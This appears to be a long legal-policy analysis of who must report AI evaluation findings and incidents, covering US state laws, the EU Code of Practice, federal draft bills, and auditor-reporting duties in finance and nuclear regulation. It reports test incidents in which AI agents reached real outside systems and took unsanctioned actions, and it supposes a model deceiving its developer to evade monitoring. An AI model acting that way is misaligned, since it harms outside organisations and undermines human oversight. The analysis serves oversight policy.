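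A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report if it cancels a release or keeps a model for its own staff. Letting an outside evaluator test a model does not count as releasing it. However, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries should include a finding that a model evades oversight inside the company, but they are a poor way for the state to learn about the weapons finding, which mainly concerns what customers could do with the model.

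The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires more detail. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if they first provide an interim version. The report describes the company's evaluations and their results, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, unless national security laws require redactions, but the public may get only a summary.

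A model report must also include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An NDA between a developer and an evaluator could therefore leave the AI Office with only the developer's account of what the evaluator reported. The Commission can use its power to demand documents to get the original report, but it has to know what to ask for.

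In the weapons dispute, the EU rules work better than the American ones. The AI Office would receive the developer's detailed evidence even though nobody had been harmed, and could question the developer's reasoning. But the report might arrive on the day of release or shortly afterwards, too late to help officials stop the launch. The Code also requires an update if new information seriously undermines the developer's reasons for accepting a risk, so a later finding by an evaluator could require the developer to report to the AI Office again.

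### The federal rule that covered test results

For a little over a year, the US government required developers to report this kind of finding to it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. The order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and red-team test results. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include any results on whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, exploit software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

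The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun compelling developers to report. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on 20 January 2025.

The order required a developer to report red-team results even if they did not qualify as incidents, the developer thought them unimportant, or it had no plans to release the model. The weapons finding would therefore probably have reached the Commerce Department. However, the interim wording covered tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer might have argued that it did not apply to an evaluator's independent work.

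Critics of the order argued that Congress had not meant the Defense Production Act for routine oversight of a civilian technology. That objection concerns the president's authority, and a legislature could still adopt the same requirement by statute. Each of the state laws provides a way for a developer to meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

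### When an evaluator's knowledge starts the clock

A developer often learns of an event from an evaluator, and the laws differ on when the reporting period begins. California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. A developer that receives an alarming report from METR could argue that it has discovered only an allegation, and that the 15 days begin when its own staff confirm the incident.

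New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If METR gave OpenAI strong evidence on a Monday morning that a model had been deceiving the company to evade monitoring, and the other conditions were met, OpenAI would have to report by Thursday morning, even if its own investigation had barely started. It could amend the report later. OpenAI could not delay the deadline just by refusing to believe METR, though it could argue that the evidence was too weak to support a reasonable belief.

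The developer's duty to report is less clear when the evaluator knows about an incident but hasn't yet told the developer. American law generally treats a company as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their duties. A testing firm that runs evaluations for a developer might count as its agent, but a nonprofit that takes no payment and chooses its own methods probably would not. Courts do not seem to have considered this question for AI evaluators. A contract could avoid much of the uncertainty by requiring the evaluator to tell a named person at the developer immediately.

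Testing companies sometimes find incidents before developers do. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* describes OpenAI's account of one that Irregular uncovered, in which a configuration error gave models access to the public internet during a test.

An evaluator can also report an incident itself, because each state must give the public a way to do so. However, officials *must* review reports from developers but *may* choose whether to review those from the public. The provisions don't release an evaluator from its NDA, and the whistleblower clauses in the California and Illinois laws cover only certain employees. The reporting channel also wouldn't suit the weapons finding, because the form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

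All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has less to report. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to have methods for identifying serious incidents, and the state laws require large developers to describe how they identify such incidents. None of the laws specifies how often a developer must search its old test records.

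### The Claude test incidents

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July, it had identified three of the four incidents in which Claude models reached outside systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in total.

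On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, which had provided the test environments, and the three organisations. It reached two of the organisations before publishing its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the activity. The account mentions no report to any government authority. Anthropic may have made one privately, and if it reported to California, the state's confidentiality rules would prevent the public from obtaining the report.

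California's law was in force, but it probably did not require a report. An unsupervised cyberattack is one kind of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, but the known harm fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was reported hurt, so the "loss of control" trigger doesn't apply. The deception trigger doesn't seem to apply either, because Anthropic found that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape its test environment and had mostly believed it was in a simulation. New York's original definition might well have covered these incidents, because the failure to isolate the tests was arguably a critical failure of a technical control.

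If the law had applied, Anthropic would have had until 8 August to report to the state. It told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and the public three days later. None of the four reporting laws requires a developer to warn the victims, who are usually best able to limit the damage. Other laws, such as data breach laws, sometimes do.

The UK's AISI had a similar problem that same week, in tests where it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and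 describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful, with no known real-world harm.

AISI began investigating within an hour of discovering the activity on 28 July, according to Cyber Daily, and published its findings on 4 August. Although AISI is part of the British government, its knowledge of the activity doesn't fulfil a developer's duties in California or the EU. Once AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI what had happened, each would have had to consider whether it knew of a reportable incident involving its own model.

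Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor tests continuously, end any run in which a model exceeds its permitted scope, and alert a human (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This should help people notice incidents sooner. The published practices set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident. Adding one would be useful now that two states are about to introduce 72-hour limits.

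### What the European Commission has done

It is unclear whether the Claude incidents counted as serious incidents under EU rules. They caused no known deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure. If Claude obtained Europeans' personal data, the Commission could perhaps argue that this breached obligations protecting fundamental rights. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious incident that involves a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 24 July, Anthropic would have had until 29 July, the day before it told the public.

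The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August. Anthropic and OpenAI gave its AI Office some documents voluntarily, but the office reportedly judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests to developers concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

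Formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

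The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of the three Claude models was an internal research model, which fits this exemption well. The defence would be weaker for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 if Anthropic had already released them when it ran the tests. The Act covers testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems intended for planned field trials, and Anthropic's tests reached real systems by mistake.

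People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to show that anyone missed a reporting deadline or that the events met the definition of a serious incident, but it would still have to show that the exemption does not apply. A legislature could settle that question by stating that a model that reaches outsiders' systems is no longer merely being tested.

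### When a finding matters to investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has separate duties to disclose information that is *material*. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts assess events that may never happen by weighing their probability and magnitude. A finding can therefore be material before it causes any harm, for example because it is likely to delay an important product or lead to an expensive lawsuit.

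On 10 November 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The disclosure was in its amended S-1, the registration document it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock market listing. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment of Anthropic's acceleration.

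No state would treat faster research as a critical safety incident, but an investor could care about it because better models may bring in more revenue, and crossing a safety threshold may lead to precautions that cost money or slow releases. The disclosure does not prove that the information was legally material, because companies often put more in a registration document than they must. They do this because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 can make them liable for a material misstatement or omission, even an innocent one.

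A listed company doesn't have to announce every material fact immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a half-truth but not over pure silence. *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021) shows how a hidden finding can turn an ordinary statement into a half-truth. Google had found a software flaw that exposed users' private data, but had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that there had been no material changes to its risks. The Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over the omission.

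In the weapons dispute, the developer might tell investors that it *believes* its safeguards are adequate. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) concerned such opinions in registration documents. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. But a company need not mention every contrary fact, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer whose more senior colleagues disagreed. Leaving out a detailed warning from an experienced evaluator would be harder to justify, especially if the company had told investors that it relies on outside testing.

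## What must a legally required audit disclose?

Reporting laws and investor rules mostly rely on developers to describe their own risks honestly. Illinois will be the first US state to require an outside check. From 2028, its SB 315 will make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. But the developer can redact the report before publishing it, state officials have a right only to the redacted version, and the auditor doesn't have to tell the state anything.

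Two federal proposals would make auditors report directly to the government, at least in some circumstances. Neither has become law.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires audits only of large frontier developers. Legislators modelled much of it on the California and New York laws, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that neither of those requires audits. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

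The Illinois General Assembly limited the audit to Section 10 of the Act, which covers the developer's safety framework, its transparency reports, its regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and the truth of its statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident. This may be an oversight, because a federal law can replace the Illinois rules only if it also requires audits of incident reporting.

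The auditor checks whether a developer did what its framework promised, not whether its model is safe. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with a weak framework can pass.

In the hypothetical dispute over a biological weapons finding, the developer's framework might promise extra safeguards for any model that gives novices serious help. The auditor would then have to judge whether the company had good grounds for deciding that its model fell below that threshold, and would need the evaluator's report to do so. But if the framework leaves the decision to the company's staff, the auditor might conclude that the staff complied when they read the report and rejected it. Since audits are annual, the model could have been on sale for months before the audit.

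### Independence and access

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though the field has not yet agreed on any for frontier AI. They must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring such experts.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor of Anthropic could not own Anthropic shares. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. An auditor probably wouldn't break these rules by hoping to be hired again next year, and nothing in the Act stops a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

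The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality requirements. The Act doesn't mention a right to test models or interview staff, so an auditor that wanted to do either might have to negotiate for it or argue that "materials" covers it.

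### What goes into the report

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10. If the developer has deviated from it in a material way, the auditor must describe the deviation, explain the reasons for it and make any recommendations for improvement. The report must also contain:

- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for them and the power to act
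- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

None of these items is a dangerous capability. The weapons finding would appear in the report if it helped to explain a deviation, but an auditor who thought the developer had complied could leave it out.

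The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

The developer can write the summary without the auditor's approval. A developer that described a critical report as favourable would risk breaking the ban on misleading statements, and readers could compare the summary with whatever remained of the report.

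### Who can check a redaction?

A developer can redact the audit report on the same grounds as its transparency reports, including to protect trade secrets or public safety. As with those reports, it must describe and justify what it removes. Each redaction must be necessary for a permitted purpose. The Act lets developers restrict an auditor's note-taking to protect "confidential business information", but the grounds for redaction don't include that phrase. A developer therefore can't redact a passage just because it is confidential. An account of how the company broke its own safety rules would rarely qualify as a trade secret, though some of the technical details might.

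State officials are badly placed to enforce these limits. The Act lets the agency and the Attorney General see the report on request, but "with redactions", so they would have to judge a missing passage by the developer's description of it. They could perhaps challenge a redaction if the developer's stated reason fits none of the permitted grounds.

The Illinois Attorney General can also sue a developer for failing to publish a compliant document, with a maximum fine of $3 million for each violation after the first. A court could order the developer to produce the full report in such a suit, but the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect that the developer had abused its power to redact.

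The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. This helps if a lawsuit or investigation begins long after the audit. The auditor has no similar duty, and the developer can forbid the auditor to keep materials, so the developer might hold the only complete copy.

The auditor knows best whether a redaction is fair. Section 10 contains the rules on redaction, so the auditor should check the developer's redactions to its framework and transparency reports, much as METR did for Anthropic's risk reports. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has written it, and those redactions go unchecked until the next year's auditor can ask for the unredacted version. If that auditor found that the developer had hidden an embarrassing passage, it would say so in a report that the developer could also redact.

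The Act neither requires nor expressly permits an auditor to tell the Attorney General about a misleading redaction straight away. It allows developers to impose confidentiality requirements on auditors and makes no exception for conversations with officials, so the auditor would have to rely on the terms of its contract or on a court's willingness to override the contract. The state's channel for reports from the public accepts only reports of critical safety incidents, and the Act's whistleblower clauses protect employees.

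The legislature could fix this by requiring the auditor to send its full report to the state at the same time as the developer. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, so officials could read them without making them public. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold these documents sometimes.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

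Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, but the Code does not require an annual compliance audit. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are evaluating, maintain adequate information security, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

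This is closer to what the weapons dispute needs, because the evaluators study the model's abilities as well as the company's paperwork. The developer's report to the AI Office must explain why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none. As in Illinois, though, the evaluators' reports reach officials through the developer, and the evaluators have no duty to send officials a copy.

The Code gives some evaluators more freedom after a model's release. Signatories must offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to look for risks that earlier tests missed. If these evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and some basic safety rules, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless exceptional circumstances require longer, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.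 The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 had no such limit, although OpenAI has signed the Code.

Unlike Illinois officials, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to do the work. The AI Act allows this when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The experts would work for the Commission, so the developer could not redact their findings before officials read them. Officials would still have to protect trade secrets, and the public might learn little. The power also helps only if the Commission knows enough to start an evaluation.

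### The draft that would license auditors

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives released a discussion draft with much stronger audit provisions. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposed that large developers hire an "independent verification organisation" every six months. The director of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, would license these organisations.

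Their auditors would check compliance and also judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The draft defines adequate measures as ones that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right question for the public, but it is very hard for an auditor to answer. An auditor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

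The auditor, not the developer, would send the report to CAISI. The auditor would have to certify that the report omitted no material information and disclose any material limits on its access. A developer could still impose confidentiality requirements, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. CAISI's director could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it.

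If new information or a new capability undermined an earlier favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days, not six months, to tell CAISI and to assess whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe. The developer would then have seven days to explain its response, and would have to attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. This would deal with a problem the Belfer Center researchers found in voluntary evaluations, where developers seldom document a specific response to a serious finding.

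In the weapons dispute, an auditor who agreed with the evaluator could therefore tell the government before the release, and CAISI would hear both sides of the scientific argument. The duty would apply only to the licensed auditor, so an evaluator working under an ordinary NDA would still have no obligation to report.

The public would learn much less under the draft than under Illinois law. Developers would not have to publish audit reports, and people could not obtain them through freedom of information requests. CAISI would publish only periodic summaries of findings across companies.

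Some of the drafting is also careless. An auditor would have to alert the US Attorney General within seven days if a developer's failure to comply with "this section" posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But that section covers audits, while the duty to follow a safety framework is in the previous section. Read literally, the provision would not require an auditor to report a developer that cooperated with the audit but ignored its own safety framework.

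A more serious problem is a confidentiality clause about information that developers and evaluators give to CAISI. Governments could not use this information "to regulate an activity" of the organisation that supplied it. But the draft also requires CAISI to refer audit results to the Attorney General for enforcement. A developer facing a penalty would surely argue that the confidentiality clause prevents this, at least for information it had supplied itself.

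The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably block at least part of the Illinois audit. Both the federal audits and the limit on state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

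| | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | CAISI's director, by granting a licence | Nobody, but evaluators register with the Commerce Department |
| How often does it report? | Yearly | Every six months, and sooner if a favourable finding no longer holds | Periodically |
| What does it judge? | Compliance with Section 10 | Compliance, and whether safety measures are adequate | The company and its frontier models |
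| When must the auditor itself alert officials? | Never | Within seven days, if new information undermines an earlier finding or non-compliance poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind |

The 72-hour deadline is shorter than the June draft's seven days, but it starts only when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that discovered a serious danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it.

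The duty also covers only an "imminent enumerated risk". The bill's test for blocking a model uses the same thresholds of harm as the state laws, but the risk must be imminent as well as foreseeable, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If the duty to report uses the same test, the weapons finding would involve a listed risk, but the developer could argue that the risk is not imminent because a novice would still need time, materials and a motive. An evaluator who is unsure whether the risk is imminent might not report it. A duty to report any credible finding of a listed risk, imminent or not, would leave that judgement to officials.

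Critics focused more on the government's powers than on the evaluators' duties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), only a federal judge could halt a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

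Unlike Illinois law, Anthropic's draft bill would require an evaluator to warn the government even if the developer objects. This is notable because Anthropic is a developer that would have to comply with the bill.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner than any of these laws or bills would require. The administration unveiled their accord on 29 September 2026, together with an executive order on "super intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

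Each company has made five commitments, according to Stan. By 31 December, it must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies may hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

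None of the five commitments concerns disclosure. Under the accord, internal teams deal with the risks that an assessment identifies, and a board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. A company could apparently keep its promise even if only its own staff and directors read the audit report.

Reporting to directors would still be useful, because they can delay a release. But it gives outsiders no way to tell a careful audit from a superficial one. The companies could improve on this without a new law or accord by giving auditors a contractual right to publish their conclusions and report serious findings to CAISI.

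### Who audits the auditors?

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who can conduct an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to review them, or set such a narrow scope that customers mistake a limited result for general approval. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

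Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Such rules might also exclude research groups like METR, which know far more about how frontier models behave than most accounting or security firms. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything. Her main criticism is sound regardless of who benefits from it, and much of it also applies to Illinois. SB 315 bans financial interests and makes auditors disclose conflicts, but no official licenses the auditors or inspects their work.

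Under the June draft, CAISI would oversee auditors and could revoke an auditor's licence, for example if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The draft would also make auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would audit frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the threat of losing a licence would then have to be auditors' main incentive to be careful.

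Developers would still choose their own auditors under the June draft, as they will in Illinois, and there is good evidence that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

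The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and there are too few qualified AI auditors to assign them entirely at random. But Illinois could adopt part of the method. It will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering SB 315. If the legislature allowed it, the state could choose the auditors itself, pay them from those fees, and have a second auditor re-examine a sample of each year's evidence.

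## Do auditors in other fields have to alert the authorities, and should AI auditors?

A state that chose and paid AI auditors itself might get more honest reports, but under Illinois law those reports would still go to the developer. Auditors in some other industries must report certain problems to the authorities. US company auditors must sometimes alert the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and British auditors of financial firms must report suspected breaches to a regulator. Suppliers to US nuclear plants must also report safety defects, and California therapists have a related duty to protect people whom a patient threatens.

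| | US company auditors | UK auditors of financial firms | US nuclear operators and suppliers | Californian therapists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | An uncorrected illegal act with a material effect on the accounts | A reasonable belief that a possible breach, or another serious problem, may matter to the regulator | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | A serious threat of violence against an identifiable person |
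| Who must hear? | The board, then the SEC | The financial regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Usually the potential victim and the police |
| How fast? | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | As soon as practicable | Two days after a director learns of the defect | No fixed deadline |
| What does silence risk? | Civil penalties and suspension | Fines, public censure or disqualification | Civil penalties, and prosecution if wilful | A lawsuit by the victim or their family |

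### Management, then the board, then the SEC

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, requires an auditor that sees signs of an illegal act to work out whether one probably occurred. If so, the auditor must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.

The auditor must go further only if three conditions hold. The illegal act must have a material effect on the company's financial statements, senior managers and the board must have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that failure must be serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or to depart from its standard report. The auditor then reports formally to the board. If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives,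 the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it resigns.

Private plaintiffs can't sue the auditor over anything it says in the report to the SEC. The report is also confidential, like the SEC's other investigative records.

Auditors rarely send these reports. The SEC received only 29 between 1996 and May 2003, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* later gave an average of about five a year over the first 15 years. By comparison, the SEC's enforcement division told the GAO that it had handled about 600 cases in its last fiscal year, and that 23 per cent of them, or roughly 140, involved accounting or auditing. The auditors may not have known about the misconduct in many of those cases, but they evidently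 weren't the SEC's main source of warnings.

The accountants' professional body explained the low number of reports by saying that companies usually fix a problem once the auditor raises it. The SEC also thinks the duty to report gives auditors leverage over managers. If so, the low number is partly a sign of success. But an auditor can also avoid the duty by deciding that an act was probably legal, or that the company's response was good enough. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report. Six had settled, five of them with suspensions of one to ten years.

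The SEC investigated every report it received. Of the 29 companies, it had taken action against eight and was still investigating ten. It closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had already made satisfactory corrections.

Fees can undermine the duty. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring and paying auditors, though the money still comes from the company. Enforcement has had weaknesses too. *The SEC's Enforcement Record against Auditors* (Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal, 2018) found that from 1996 to 2009 the SEC was less likely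 to name the largest audit firms as defendants, even after adjusting for the severity of the violation and the type of client.

Section 10A would not help with the disputed weapons finding, because releasing a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal and the danger to the public has little to do with the company's accounts. Its reporting sequence is more useful than the conditions that trigger it, because the company gets a chance to act first and the report then goes to the government whether or not the company agrees.

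### Britain's duty to report a suspicion

Britain's Banking Act 1987 allowed a bank's auditor to warn the Bank of England without breaching confidentiality, but didn't require the auditor to do so. The bank BCCI collapsed in 1991 after years of fraud, and Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry recommended turning the permission into a duty. The government did so in 1994.

Under section 342 of the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, an auditor breaches no duty by giving a regulator information or an opinion in good faith, whether or not the regulator asked for it, if the auditor reasonably believes it is relevant to the regulator's work. An equivalent provision in an AI law would let evaluators report to officials despite an NDA.

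HM Treasury's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* require an auditor to report to the regulator if the auditor reasonably believes that a firm may no longer qualify for its authorisation, may be about to fail, or may have broken a regulatory requirement in a way that may be materially significant to the regulator. The auditor doesn't need proof and doesn't have to wait for the firm to respond. If the firm is a bank or an investment firm, its management must be told at the same time as the regulator, unless there are compelling reasons against it. Parliament listed these regulations in 2023 for eventual revocation, but section 342 of the Act still lets the Treasury impose a duty to report.

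The accounting firm PwC's audit of London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold bonds to the public, shows how low this threshold is. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Final Notice* (2024), LCF withheld basic documents such as bank statements, gave PwC false information, and had a senior manager who behaved aggressively towards the auditors. By 8 September 2016, PwC suspected fraud. Its audit team consulted the firm's lawyers and risk managers, and sent an internal report about possible money laundering. In October, PwC decided it had enough evidence after all and approved the accounts. It never told the FCA about its suspicions.

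The FCA fined PwC £15 million. It made no finding on whether PwC still suspected fraud when it approved the accounts, because PwC had to report its earlier belief either way. LCF had issued bonds worth about £10 million by the end of the year that PwC audited, and £237 million by the time it collapsed in January 2019.

A similar rule would simplify the weapons dispute. An evaluator that reasonably believed the model was dangerous would have to report that belief, even if the developer's staff later persuaded it otherwise. Officials could then consider both the original concern and the reasons for dropping it.

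But the British duty has rarely had visible consequences. PwC's fine came almost eight years after the audit, and the FCA said it had never fined an audit firm before. A report from PwC might not have saved investors' money. An independent inquiry by Dame Elizabeth Gloster concluded in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised LCF effectively, despite warnings from other people.

### Nuclear testers have to report too

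The US nuclear rules are a closer model for AI, because they concern physical danger and apply before anyone is hurt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually called Part 21, covers companies that build or run nuclear facilities or supply "basic components", the parts on which safety depends. The definition of a basic component includes safety-related inspection, testing and consulting services, whoever performs them. A laboratory that tests a valve for a reactor can therefore have its own duty to report. Each contract for a basic component must specify that Part 21 applies.

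A company that finds a deviation from a technical requirement has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard, which means a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. If the company needs longer, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) an interim report. It must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days of identifying a defect, and that person must notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30. A supplier that can't judge the hazard must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it.

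The duty to notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) falls on individuals as well as companies. Directors who knowingly fail to notify it can face civil penalties, and wilful violations can be crimes. A director doesn't have to report something if they know the NRC has already been told about it in writing.

Part 21 has weaknesses that an AI law should avoid. The 60 days begin when someone completes the document that first identifies the problem, so a company can delay the deadline by not writing it. Companies have also misunderstood the rules. In 2011, the NRC's inspector general found that the operators of more than a quarter of US reactors did not ordinarily report defects under Part 21 unless a separate rule on plant events also required it, partly because the NRC's guidance was unclear.

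The timetable would also be too slow for AI. The evaluation and notification stages can take almost ten weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases occur about every 110 days.

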